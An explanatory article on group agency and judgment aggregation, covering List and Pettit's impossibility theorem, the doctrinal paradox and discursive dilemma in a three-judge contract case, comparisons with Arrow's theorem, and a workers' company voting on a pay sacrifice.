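# Group agency and the control of collective decisions: the impossibility results of List and Pettit and their successors

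## What a group agent is and what it means to control one

A group agent is an organised group, such as a company, a church or a state, that can form beliefs and goals and act on them much as a single person does. Lawyers have long treated companies as agents through a legal fiction, and philosophers disagree about whether such agency is real. Much of the recent debate draws on judgment aggregation, the formal study of how to combine several people's yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one set of judgments for the group.

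In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved the first impossibility theorem in this field. They showed that no voting rule meeting four modest-looking conditions can guarantee that a group's judgments are consistent with one another. In 2008 Franz Dietrich and List proved another, which limits how far individual members can each keep control of part of the group's decision. In *Group agency* (2011), List and Pettit built such results into a general theory. They hold that group agents exist over and above the individuals who compose them, that this claim does not depend on mysterious social forces, and that law, morality and politics must take account of it.

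### When a group counts as an agent

List and Pettit define an agent by three conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient. First, it has representational states, such as a person's beliefs, which depict its surroundings. Second, it has motivational states, such as a person's desires or goals, which specify how things should be. Third, it can process the two together and intervene when its surroundings don't match a goal. Anything that meets all three conditions is therefore an agent, whether or not it has a brain.

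List and Pettit's simplest example of an agent is a robot, and Pettit (2023) returns to it in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's one goal is to keep the bottles and cups on a table top standing upright. It scans the table and, when it detects a bottle on its side, rolls up to it, grips it and lifts it, adjusting to the bottle's size and distance. It can fail because odd lighting gives it a false representation of where a cup is, or because it locates the cup correctly but then knocks it to the floor. A sunflower that turns with the sun does not qualify as an agent, because Pettit requires an agent to pursue its goal through changes in circumstance much larger than a shift in the angle of the light.

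A family can also meet the conditions. Paskalev (2011), in *Leviathans Welcome!*, a review of the book, imagines a family of three deciding whether to buy a car; call them Anna, Ben and Clara. Suppose they use some regular method to agree on what the family takes to be true, namely that the bus no longer runs early enough and that there is money in the account. They plan on the basis of these beliefs even when one of them privately disagrees. The family's goal is to get everyone to work and school on time. When the bus timetable prevents this, the family acts through its members, as Anna signs for a car and Ben clears the garage.

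Paskalev holds that such a family becomes an agent in its own right if it votes on the reasons for buying and lets the answer follow. Pettit's standard is somewhat stricter. He describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together intentionally, but they have no standing way of making plans, so nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A family that votes once on a car and never decides anything together again is like these rescuers. But if a family has settled ways of taking up new questions and revising old answers (the bus comes back, petrol doubles in price, Ben loses his job), then there is a fact about what the family would do, and the three conditions hold of the family as well as of its members.

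List and Pettit say that the members' attitudes, taken together, fix the attitudes of the group, so treating the family as an agent does not add a fourth person to the household. But the group's attitude on one question may depend on its members' attitudes on others. What the family concludes about buying may depend on what its members think about need and money, and hardly at all on what each of them thinks about buying. In a phrase that Paskalev quotes, the autonomy of a group agent is "epistemological rather than ontological". An observer who knows the members' opinions on some question may still be unable to predict the group's, and does better to treat the group as having a view. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit conclude that people who deal with a group agent, or assess its responsibility, need to attend to its attitudes as those of a single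 agent.

### Agenda, judgment set, profile and aggregation function

Stating the theorems requires more exact language, which the family's decision can illustrate. Let *p* be the proposition "we need a car" and *q* the proposition "we can afford a car". The agenda is the set of propositions and their negations that the group must judge, which here is {*p*, not-*p*, *q*, not-*q*}.

A judgment set contains the propositions on the agenda that one member, or the group, accepts. It is consistent if everything in it can be true at once, and complete if it includes either the proposition or its negation from every pair. If Anna accepts {*p*, *q*}, Ben accepts {*p*, not-*q*} and Clara accepts {not-*p*, *q*}, their three judgment sets together form a profile. Each person has four possible consistent and complete judgment sets, so a family of three has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles.

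An aggregation function is a rule that turns each admissible profile into one judgment set for the group. Majority voting on each proposition is one example. In the profile above, *p* and *q* each win by two to one, so the family accepts {*p*, *q*}. Always adopting Anna's judgment set is also an aggregation function, and so is accepting {*p*, *q*} whatever anyone thinks. The definition rules out very little. Even if the family's judgment set must always be consistent and complete, there are 4 to the power of 64 different functions, roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros, and most of them are absurd.

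Theorists therefore impose conditions on the rule. Universal domain requires it to work for every profile of consistent and complete judgment sets, which in the family means all 64. Collective rationality requires the group's judgment set to be consistent and complete. In their book, List and Pettit call these two conditions together robust group rationality. Anonymity requires all members to count equally, so the result stays the same if Anna and Clara exchange judgment sets. This rules out a dictatorship by Anna. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions, so if two votes suffice for *p*, two votes suffice for *q*. The unanimity principle requires the group to accept whatever every member accepts.

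Majority voting passes all five tests on this small agenda because *p* and *q* are independent, so any combination of answers is consistent. It can fail when the family adds "we should buy the car", a proposition that depends on both. The 2002 theorem shows that universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity are incompatible for agendas with links of this kind.

### Three requirements on a well-designed group

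A group can meet the conditions of agency and still be ignorant, easy to manipulate or oppressive. List and Pettit therefore set three requirements, or desiderata, for the design of a group agent. The epistemic desideratum is that the group should be able to form accurate judgments about the world. They show that, under certain conditions, a group becomes more accurate by having many members contribute to a judgment, by breaking a question into parts, or by giving different parts to different people. The incentive-compatibility desideratum is that the design should keep working when members pursue their own advantage, as they often do. The control desideratum is that the group should respect its members' rights and freedoms.

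Political theorists still use the scheme. In *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure*, Kwok and Li (2026) apply all three requirements to companies. Drawing on findings from sociology and organisation studies, they conclude that the link between a good corporate agent and an egalitarian structure is more than a coincidence. The requirements alone do not support this conclusion, which also depends on evidence about how real organisations behave.

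List and Pettit use "spheres of control" to make the idea of respect for rights and freedoms precise enough for a theorem. In Paskalev's paraphrase, the group gives an individual member full and sole control over certain propositions on its agenda. If the member accepts one of these propositions, the group accepts it, and if the member rejects it, the group rejects it. The standard term for such a member is "decisive" on that proposition. A weak version, known as minimal rights, requires only that at least two members each be decisive on at least one proposition and its negation.

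Suppose only Ben has a long journey to work, and the money for the car would come out of Anna's savings. Then it is reasonable to let Ben decide whether the family needs a car and Anna decide whether it can afford one. This arrangement satisfies minimal rights. It also respects unanimity, because if all three accept *p* then Ben does. It never produces an inconsistency, because *p* and *q* are independent. Clara has no sphere yet. She would need a matter of her own on the agenda, perhaps whether she takes driving lessons.

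This arrangement violates anonymity, however, because the family's answer may change if Ben and Anna exchange judgment sets. It also violates systematicity, because the family settles *p* and *q* in different ways. Granting members special spheres therefore means dropping two of the conditions behind the 2002 theorem. An impossibility remains even without them, as Dietrich and List's 2008 theorem shows for agendas whose propositions constrain one another in the right way. In the book's version, no aggregation function satisfies robust group rationality, the unanimity principle and the control desideratum together.

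Paskalev calls this the least satisfying part of the book. He writes that protected spheres have been a political ideal since at least 1789 but give no guidance in hard cases, and he asks where anyone would draw the boundaries in the dispute over the Danish cartoons of Muhammad. The complaint is fair in practice, but it does not affect the impossibility result, which holds wherever one draws the boundaries, as long as at least two people each have a sphere.

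### Why members need control

The case for the control desideratum begins with the power that a group agent has over its members. It can assign them tasks, spend their contributions and penalise them for refusing. Pettit's later paper shows why it is a weak defence of this power to say that members have agreed to it and can leave. Human beings, unlike ants or bees, sustain a group agent only by knowingly going along with what it requires, but they need not do so voluntarily. A worker who joins a company to avoid starvation takes part intentionally, and may even do so gladly if the wages are good, but has no acceptable alternative. Citizens are even more constrained, since most of them live permanently under a state that holds a monopoly of power over them.

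The republican idea of freedom, with which Pettit has long been associated, underlies this concern. Republicans think that dependence on others is enough to make a person unfree, whereas on the more familiar view somebody must interfere with the person's choices. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) states the republican view as the claim that others dominate a person merely by having an unconstrained ability to frustrate that person's choices, even if they never use it. A kindly master therefore still dominates a slave. Interference can also occur without domination. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only a day after he asks. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice, but on his own terms and under his control.

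Applied to the state, the idea implies that a state is legitimate only if its members control it. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares theories that base a state's legitimacy on the benefits it brings, on its merits, or on the relation between its will and the will of its people. He prefers the last kind and argues that, of three versions of it, only the one based on control keeps individuals free from domination.

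It is less clear how much of this argument List and Pettit mean to apply to companies and clubs. Paskalev observes that they hardly mention republican freedom in the book, so readers have to draw the connection from Pettit's other work. The argument is strongest for groups that are hard to leave, and weaker for a chess club, where a member who dislikes the committee's power can stop coming.

### Four questions about control

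So far "control" has mainly meant a member's control over his or her own matters, such as Ben's over the need for a car or Anna's over her savings. The control desideratum concerns only this kind of control. It applies when a climate panel leaves each part of an assessment to the specialists in that part, and when two people each claim a say over whether they themselves read a scandalous book. It also applies when each agent in a team of AI agents has the final word on its speciality, though there the control is a power rather than a right.

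The members' joint control over the group differs from each member's control over a sphere of his or her own. A citizen may have complete authority over her own religion but no influence on the defence budget. Paskalev stresses this difference and accuses List and Pettit of neglecting it. They show that individual spheres conflict with group rationality, then recommend a suitable organisational culture, accountability and safeguards against arbitrary action. Paskalev says these are good remedies for a group that its members no longer jointly control, but they don't give any member an individual sphere.

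Joint control is hard to achieve. In earlier work that Paskalev quotes, Pettit described a choice between two risks. A group that follows its members' opinion on every issue may become irrational, while a group that reasons as a unit may adopt views that its members do not share. Paskalev calls the resulting distance between group and members a rationality gap. He suggests that the gap can also close when members come round to the group's view, and he cites British opinion on the Iraq war, which he says swung from opposition to support within a week of the government's final decision. Such a shift would narrow the gap, but members do not gain control of a group by adopting whatever it has decided.

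Ingham and Lovett report the further puzzle that if the people control their officials merely because they could coordinate against them, countless other groups whose members could coordinate must also have the power to dominate. Three judges who must give reasons for a verdict and the members of a workers' company who vote on a pay sacrifice both face the problem of joint control in its purest form.

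List and Pettit can hold a group responsible for its acts only if the group controls them. On their account, a group does this by maintaining procedures that form its attitudes and ensure that some member carries them out. The case of a ferry company and its employees depends on whether that is enough. In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) denies that groups have even the more basic control over how they form their attitudes. Moen argues that groups consist of individuals who interact strategically, and that good explanations in social science should refer to those individuals and leave group agents out. Even if that conclusion is wrong, some individuals, usually members, chose the group's procedures. Members can also do much to influence the group's decisions once a procedure is in place, as when members of a tenure committee vote strategically.

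The people who choose the procedure may also be outside the group, which raises the question of an outsider's control. Paskalev points out that governments routinely ask an industry to organise and regulate itself, under threat of legislation. In the family's case, a grandmother might offer to pay for the car and set the terms of the vote. She casts no vote, and majority voting still treats Anna, Ben and Clara exactly alike, yet she has decided which propositions are on the agenda and which aggregation function applies. The formal definitions include nothing that represents her. A panel of language models whose votes a program pools, or a team of AI agents with specialist powers, always has someone in the grandmother's position. This is the deployer, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the system and usually picks its members as well.

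## Three judges decide a contract case

A court must usually settle several issues before it can rule on a claim, and the law determines which answers make the claim succeed. A family voting separately on whether it needs a car and whether it can afford one cannot contradict itself, because neither answer constrains the other, but a court's ruling has to fit its answers on the issues. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that judges who each reason faultlessly may therefore reach opposite verdicts as a group, depending on whether they vote on each issue or on the claim itself.

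### The doctrinal paradox

The best-known example comes from Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*. A plaintiff sues over a broken contract, and three judges hear the case. By law the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it, and not otherwise. The judges hold these views:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
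| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons consistently. Judge 2 thinks the contract is valid but sees no breach. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did what the contract forbids, but that the contract was never valid. Both therefore reject liability. Yet two judges find a valid contract, two find a breach, and only one finds the defendant liable.

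The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote only on the verdict, but the plaintiff wins if they vote on each issue and then apply the law to the results. Legal theorists call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. The example simplifies American contract law. Mongin (2012) notes in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* that Kornhauser and Sager also studied real cases, but that these were too intricate to make the paradox striking.

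Voting on the verdict gives full weight to the conclusion each judge would have reached alone. Voting on the issues ensures that the court's ruling, like each judge's own, rests on the reasons the law recognises. A court that dismisses the claim by two to one cannot explain the dismissal from its majority findings, because a majority found everything that liability requires. Kornhauser and Sager recommend that judges address the conflict openly and take a "metavote" on which method to use. They say the judges should first discuss questions such as whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it, whether the issues are independent, and how serious the consequences would be.

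The difficulty can arise even when the judges do not sit together. Mongin reads Kornhauser and Sager as first concerned with the consistency of the law over time. Three judges might decide in separate courts, and a fourth would then have to choose between following their verdicts and following their findings.

### The discursive dilemma

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, ask what the court believes if it accepts whatever a majority of its judges accept, rather than which of the two methods it should use. On the same votes, the court believes that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. Under the law, these cannot all be true. List and Pettit call this a discursive dilemma because the court faces the choice Pettit described, between following its members on every question and reasoning as a unit.

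The contradiction arises because different majorities support the two findings, and only Judge 1 belongs to both. A promotions committee may face the same problem when it judges whether a candidate is qualified, experienced and likely to get on with colleagues. So may a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then must vote in September on whether to cut other spending. Its members never vote on all three questions at once, but the earlier results limit what the party can consistently decide. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions of the pattern to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

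Mongin has two objections to the generalisation. In the version he criticises, the judges vote on the legal rule itself ("liable if and only if contract and breach") as well as the facts, although the rule may be more like a command than a proposition that is true or false. One can meet this objection by writing liability as "contract and breach", which builds the rule into the logic so that the judges don't vote on it. His second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the general version treats all three propositions alike, even though a contract and a breach are reasons for holding the defendant liable and liability is no reason for believing that there was a contract.

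### What the 2002 theorem asks of a rule

The 2002 theorem excludes most of the rules the judges could use instead of majority voting. Let *p* now be "there was a valid contract" and *q* "there was a breach". The court's agenda consists of *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*", and their negations. List and Pettit prove that, for any group of two or more members, no aggregation function on this agenda satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity together. The result also holds for every larger agenda that includes this one.

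Universal domain looks reasonable because a court cannot choose how its judges will disagree, and it has to rule anyway. List and Pettit call the condition "scarcely contestable". It covers only judges whose own views are consistent and complete, which real judges' views may not always be. This restriction makes the theorem stronger, because allowing judges with inconsistent or incomplete views would not fix a rule that already fails without them.

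Collective rationality matters because a court that doesn't say whether the contract was valid leaves the dispute unresolved, and a court whose verdict contradicts its findings can't justify the verdict. List and Pettit also require the group to accept whatever follows logically from what it accepts, but a group whose judgments are complete and can all be true together already does this.

The case for anonymity is that it may matter how many judges found a breach, but not which ones.

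Systematicity requires independence, meaning that the court's judgment on a proposition depends only on the judges' views on that proposition. It also requires the same standard for every proposition, including negations, so if two votes establish a breach, two votes also establish that there was no breach. List and Pettit defend this as even-handedness between propositions, and a court that needed three votes to find a contract but only one to find a breach would look odd. But they concede in a note that systematicity is "undeniably a demanding condition". A legal system designed to protect defendants might well make "breach" harder to establish than "no breach".

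Many rules satisfy universal domain, anonymity and systematicity, including majority voting, a two-thirds rule, a rule that accepts only what everyone accepts, and even a rule that always adopts the minority view. The conditions conflict only when the group's judgments must also be consistent and complete.

### The proof

The proof first shows that if two propositions have equally many supporters, the court must accept both or reject both. Under systematicity, the court applies one fixed test to every proposition, and the result depends only on which judges accept that proposition. Suppose Judges 1 and 2 exchange their judgment sets. Universal domain allows the new profile, and anonymity requires the court's judgments to stay the same. So the test must give the same answer when Judges 1 and 3 accept a proposition as when Judges 2 and 3 do. Repeated exchanges extend this to any two sets of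 supporters of the same size.

Now return to the judges in the table and count:

| Proposition | Supporters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Judges 1 and 2 | 2 |
| *q* | Judges 1 and 3 | 2 |
| not both *p* and *q* | Judges 2 and 3 | 2 |

The court must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, it holds that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that there were not both. If it rejects them, it must also accept their negations, by completeness, so it holds that there was no contract, that there was no breach, and that there were both. The court contradicts itself either way, which proves the theorem for three members.

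If a rule for three judges depends only on how many of them support a proposition, it must specify whether the court accepts the proposition with zero, one, two or three supporters, so there are sixteen such rules. But when two judges support a proposition, one supports its negation, and the court must accept exactly one of the pair. The same constraint applies when three judges support a proposition and none supports its negation. Only four rules meet both constraints: the court can accept what a majority supports, what a minority supports, what an odd number of judges support, or what an even number support. All four produce a contradiction with the judges in the table. Under the majority and even-number rules, the court accepts *p* and *q* but denies that both hold. Under the minority and odd-number rules, it rejects *p* and *q* but accepts that both hold.

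The same argument applies to larger odd groups if we add judges in pairs, with one judge in each pair accepting both *p* and *q* and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to *p*, one to *q* and one to "not both", so the three propositions still have equal support. Each has three supporters on a court of five and five on a court of nine.

The impossibility is easier to prove for groups with an even number of members. Suppose half the members accept *p* and the other half accept not-*p*. Since the two propositions have equally many supporters, the group either accepts both and is inconsistent, or accepts neither and is incomplete. This argument doesn't need any connection between propositions, so a family of four could fail in this way over the single question of whether it needs a car. List and Pettit point out that the theorem is not only about ties, because it also holds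 for odd groups, where members with consistent and complete judgments can never tie.

### What vote totals leave out

List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, trace the clash between these mild-looking conditions to the step in the proof that reduces the judgments to vote totals. They imagine a second court in which every judge's views are inconsistent. Two judges find a contract and a breach but deny liability, while the third finds neither a contract nor a breach but holds the defendant liable. The totals are two to one for the contract, two to one for the breach, and two to one against liability, exactly as on the court of Judges 1, 2 and 3.

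Nobody would be surprised if the majority on a court of poor logicians contradicted itself, but someone who sees only the vote totals cannot tell the two courts apart. List and Pettit offer two responses. One is to keep the conditions and explain the paradox by the indistinguishable totals. The other is to conclude, as Saari did about rankings, that we should not discard all information about whether the members are rational and then expect a rational result.

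Saari's view is more persuasive for a court, which normally knows how each judge reasoned. Mongin makes a related point about systematicity. The informal dilemma is between responsiveness to members and collective rationality, but the theorem also needs systematicity. He thinks the only reason to assume systematicity is technical convenience, because it disregards what the propositions mean. If he is right, the natural response is to treat the verdict differently from the findings that support it, for instance by voting only on the reasons, as a workers' company might when it considers a pay sacrifice.

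### Comparison with Arrow's theorem

List and Pettit compare their 2002 impossibility theorem with the most famous one about voting, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem on rankings. They begin with a positive result. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a single choice between two options, majority voting is the only rule that works for all combinations of votes, treats voters equally, treats the options equally, and responds positively when a voter changes sides. May's theorem does not cover groups that choose among more than two options or vote on several connected propositions.

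Adding options leads to a paradox that Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose the three judges rank candidates *x*, *y* and *z* for a post. Judge 1 prefers *x* to *y* to *z*, Judge 2 prefers *y* to *z* to *x*, and Judge 3 prefers *z* to *x* to *y*. Majorities of two to one then prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, so the group's preferences form a cycle. According to Mongin, Condorcet wrote that the propositions the majority chooses form an "inconsistent system".

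Arrow showed that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He proved that no rule for turning the members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy four conditions at once. The rule must work for every combination of rankings. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too (the weak Pareto principle). The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how the members rank those two. Finally, no member may be a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.

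"*x* is better than *y*", "*y* is better than *z*" and "*z* is better than *x*" have two supporters each, as do *p*, *q* and "not both" in the court case. If the group judges each proposition only by its number of supporters, it must accept all three or reject all three, and its ranking is circular in one direction or the other. List and Pettit use this argument to prove an impossibility theorem for rankings.

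Neither List and Pettit's theorem nor Arrow's follows directly from the other. Arrow rules out only a dictator, while List and Pettit require full anonymity. He also lets the group apply different standards to different pairs of options, which systematicity forbids, and lets members rank options as equal. In these respects Arrow assumes less and proves more. But he needs the Pareto principle, while List and Pettit assume nothing about unanimity.

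One could turn the court's problem into one of Arrow's by treating each complete set of findings as a candidate, but this requires each judge's ranking of the sets, and a judge's vote shows only which set he or she favours. List and Pettit construct rankings for the three judges on which "no contract, but a breach" beats every other combination in a head-to-head vote. Those judges face a discursive dilemma even though their majority preferences contain no cycle.

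Translating rankings into judgments works better than the reverse. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) represent a ranking as a set of judgments of the form "*x* is better than *y*" and build the rules of ranking into the logic. They then derive Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, as a corollary of a general theorem about judgments. This was their answer to critics who had asked whether the new field was repeating existing work. They suspect, but have not proved, that there is no useful translation from judgments back into rankings. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends this work to groups that judge modal propositions, which concern what is possible or necessary.

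### From anonymity to dictatorship

Mongin (2018) writes that more sophisticated theorems soon superseded List and Pettit's 2002 theorem. They start from weaker conditions, so they leave a group fewer ways to avoid the impossibility.

Dropping the anonymity condition makes little difference. Pauly and van Hees (2006) prove in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation* that, on the court's agenda, the only rules satisfying universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one member's judgment set. Giving some judges more votes than others therefore doesn't help. Suppose the presiding judge on a court of five has three votes and the others have one each, so four of the seven votes decide. If the presiding judge accepts both *p* and *q*, one colleague accepts only *p*, another accepts only *q*, and the last two accept neither,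 then *p* and *q* get four votes each, but "*p* and *q*" gets only three.

The scope of the result depends on the agenda. Dietrich and List extend it to all agendas they call minimally connected, where the only possibility besides a dictator is an inverse dictator, whose every judgment the group reverses. Such an agenda must contain at least three propositions that cannot all be true, although any smaller selection of them can, as with *p*, *q* and "not both". It must also meet a more technical condition, which excludes some agendas that seem likely to cause the same problem. For example, the judges might have to decide whether the plaintiff broke the contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether exactly one of them did. If the court accepts whatever an odd number of its three judges accept, it satisfies all four conditions of the 2002 theorem and never contradicts itself. Nobody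 would want such a court, though, because one vote would establish a breach and a second vote in favour would undo it.

Relaxing systematicity makes more difference. Suppose a court keeps independence but finds a contract, a breach or liability only if all three judges do, and otherwise accepts the negation. This violates systematicity, since one vote is enough for "no breach" while "breach" needs three. The court is always consistent, because all the judges accept "*p* and *q*" exactly when all accept *p* and all accept *q*. It also treats the judges equally and respects the unanimity principle.

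The drawback is that every judge can block a finding of liability. A theorem by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, which Mongin reports, shows that on the court's agenda, every rule meeting three conditions gives at least one member a veto over at least one proposition. The rule must satisfy independence, extra support must never turn an acceptance into a rejection, and the group must be able to reach any consistent and complete judgment set.

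Dietrich and List show that on more tightly connected agendas, independence, the unanimity principle, universal domain and collective rationality together allow only a dictatorship. The agenda must be minimally connected, and a chain of reasoning must be able to lead from any proposition on it to any other. At each step, accepting one proposition, together with some others, requires accepting the next. In the contract case, these chains lead from findings for the plaintiff to findings against him but never back, so accepting "no contract" never requires accepting "breach". Rankings are different, because denying that *x* is better than *y* means ranking *y* above *x*. This is why Arrow's theorem yields a dictator while the contract case allows a court with vetoes.

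Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman proved that these requirements on the agenda are both necessary and sufficient for the impossibility. If a group has at least three members and a finite agenda does not meet the requirements, some rule without a dictator satisfies all the other conditions. Pauly and van Hees proved a further theorem that does not require unanimity but applies only to certain richer agendas. As Mongin states it, the group must either have a dictator or return the same judgments whatever its members think.

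### How often the contradiction arises

All these theorems concern what a rule can guarantee. A rule that meets every condition of the 2002 theorem except collective rationality fails for at least one profile, but it may work for nearly all the others. The three judges, like the family of three, have 64 possible profiles. Majority voting produces a contradiction only when one judge accepts both *p* and *q*, another only *p*, and the third only *q*. That happens in six profiles, or about 9 per cent. In the other 58, a vote on the verdict and a vote on the issues give the same result. Contradictions may well be rarer in real courts, since judges who hear the same evidence probably agree more often than by chance.

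The paradox can be much more or much less likely in larger groups. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls the paradox's practical importance unclear, and cites work by List on when its probability tends to zero and when it tends to one. For example, suppose the members of a very large group judge independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of accepting *p* and a 60 per cent chance of accepting *q*. About 36 per cent will accept both, so the group is almost certain to contradict itself under majority voting. If the chances are 80 per cent, about 64 per cent will accept both, and the group will almost never contradict itself.

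The votes of the three judges can support either verdict, but a court that settles its method before it hears the case will reach only one of them and can give reasons for the method, so its decision need not be arbitrary. List and Pettit present the theorems as guidance on when collective decisions can succeed, and warn against reading them as proof that a certain kind of democratic aggregation is impossible. Dietrich and List likewise value the theorems for identifying which conditions a group must relax. Still, in the six profiles where the methods disagree, whoever chooses the method decides whether the plaintiff wins, without any judge changing his or her mind.

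## A workers' company votes on a pay sacrifice

When the three judges vote issue by issue, the court finds the defendant liable although two of them would have dismissed the claim. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives an example in which the same method goes against every member of a group. The employees of a company, who also own it, must decide whether to forgo a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They have agreed to settle the matter by three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the measure would be effective, and whether the members could each bear the loss of pay. A worker who answers yes to all three supports the sacrifice, and any other worker opposes it. Pettit supposes that after discussion three workers hold these views:

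| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each worker rejects exactly one premise, which is enough to make that worker oppose the sacrifice. But they reject different premises, so every premise wins by two votes to one even though nobody supports the sacrifice. Larger groups can produce a wider gap. If ten workers each rejected a different one of ten premises, every premise would win by nine votes to one and the proposal would still have no supporters.

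Each worker can hold any of eight consistent and complete judgment sets, so there are 512 possible profiles for the three of them. Majority voting produces a contradiction in 42 of these, or about 8 per cent. All three workers oppose the sacrifice in only six of those 42, including Pettit's, so his case is extreme.

The four conditions of List and Pettit's 2002 theorem conflict on this agenda too. In a group of three, only the majority, minority, odd-number and even-number rules passed the preliminary tests in the court case. Majority voting fails on the votes in the table above. If each worker accepts only one premise, and no two accept the same one, then under the odd-number rule the company accepts all three premises but rejects the sacrifice. If all three workers accept the danger and reject the other two premises, then under the minority and even-number rules the company denies the danger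 but accepts the sacrifice. The company therefore has to give up at least one condition, and each option has drawbacks.

### Restricting the profiles

The company could keep majority voting if it could count on its workers to disagree only in certain patterns. List's best-known pattern is unidimensional alignment. A profile is unidimensionally aligned if one can line the members up from left to right so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. Those who accept may be on the left for one proposition and on the right for another.

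Suppose Worker A accepts all three premises, Worker B accepts the danger and the measure but thinks the loss unbearable, and Worker C accepts only the danger. In the order A, B, C they are aligned. The majority accepts the danger and the measure, thinks the loss unbearable and rejects the sacrifice, as B does. When the number of members is odd, any side that contains more than half of the line must include the middle member, so the majority agrees with that member on every proposition. The group's judgments are therefore consistent if the middle member's are.

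Pettit's three workers cannot form such a line. Each is the lone dissenter on a different premise, and a lone dissenter on any proposition has to stand at one end, but a line has only two ends.

Workers can be aligned without agreeing on any answer, as long as they disagree along one dimension, such as how much they would give up for safety. Discussion might align them by showing them what underlies their disagreement, but this isn't guaranteed, and in Pettit's example the workers have already discussed the matter. A company that relied on alignment would therefore need another method for when its members weren't aligned. Alignment is also stricter than consistency requires. If each worker accepts a different premise and rejects the rest, the workers aren't aligned, yet the majority rejects everything and is consistent.

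### Leaving questions open

A company that gives up completeness may decline to judge some propositions. If it accepts only what every worker accepts, then with the votes in Pettit's example it rejects the sacrifice and takes no view on the danger, the measure or the loss.

A threshold somewhat below unanimity also prevents contradictions in a larger company. The three premises and "no sacrifice" cannot all be true, so no consistent worker accepts all four propositions. If the company required more than three quarters of the workers to accept a proposition, it could not accept all four either. Fewer than a quarter of the workers would reject each one, so the four groups of rejecters together could not include everybody, and at least one worker would have to accept all four. The required threshold rises with the number of premises, and must exceed two thirds in the contract case and ten elevenths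 when there are ten premises.

The company can avoid contradiction and still reason badly. Suppose 40 of 100 workers accept all three premises, and the other 60 split into three groups of 20, each rejecting a different premise. Every premise gets 80 votes and passes. The sacrifice gets 40 votes and its rejection gets 60, so neither passes. The company therefore accepts every premise but has no position on the conclusion that follows from them. Requiring unanimity prevents this, because workers who all accept the premises will all accept the conclusion. But as Pettit points out, a group that insists on unanimity would be unable to agree on many pressing questions.

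Having no position can also favour one side. Until the company takes a position on the sacrifice, it presumably pays out the rise and leaves the wiring alone, as if it had voted no.

The workers could instead vote only on the sacrifice and not on the reasons for it. The proposal then fails by three votes to none, so every worker gets the decision he or she wanted. But the company can't explain the decision, because the workers rejected the proposal for different reasons. A thinks the measure is useless, B sees no serious danger and C can't afford the sacrifice. This may not matter if the question never comes up again, but if the electricity supplier asks next month whether the company considers its wiring dangerous, the company can't answer from the result of the vote.

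### Letting one worker decide

The company can solve the logical problem by giving up anonymity and always adopting one worker's judgment set. If that worker is C, the company holds that the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss unbearable, and it keeps the pay rise. Smaller departures from equality, such as extra votes for a manager, do not help as long as the company keeps systematicity and the other conditions. Pauly and van Hees showed that only a dictatorship satisfies those conditions on agendas like the court's.

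The obvious drawback is that the other workers have no say in a company they own. The company also ignores what they know. A may be the only electrician, but if C decides, A's doubts about the measure have no effect. Drawing the dictator by lot before each decision would give all three the same chance to decide, but A's knowledge would still go unused whenever someone else won. The company could also contradict last year's decision whenever a different person was drawn.

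### Treating reasons and conclusions differently

Systematicity, the last of the four conditions, requires the same test for every proposition. A premise-based procedure violates it by counting votes on the three premises and ignoring votes on the conclusion. In Pettit's description, a chairperson takes a show of hands on each premise, and the decision follows logically from the results. Here, the company makes the sacrifice.

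The company is now consistent, but it has broken the unanimity principle as well as systematicity. It imposes the sacrifice even though all three workers reject it. It more often imposes a sacrifice that only two of them reject. The premise-based company would accept the sacrifice in 64 of the 512 profiles, and most workers oppose it in 42 of those.

Whether this is tolerable depends on the premises. If A is wrong about the measure, two colleagues can reasonably outvote A on it, and A may even come to see their agreement as evidence. The loss of pay is different because C, who says it is unbearable, presumably knows more about C's own finances than A or B do. Pettit uses the case to show how far a group's judgment can depart from its members' judgments, and does not ask whether C alone should settle some of these premises.

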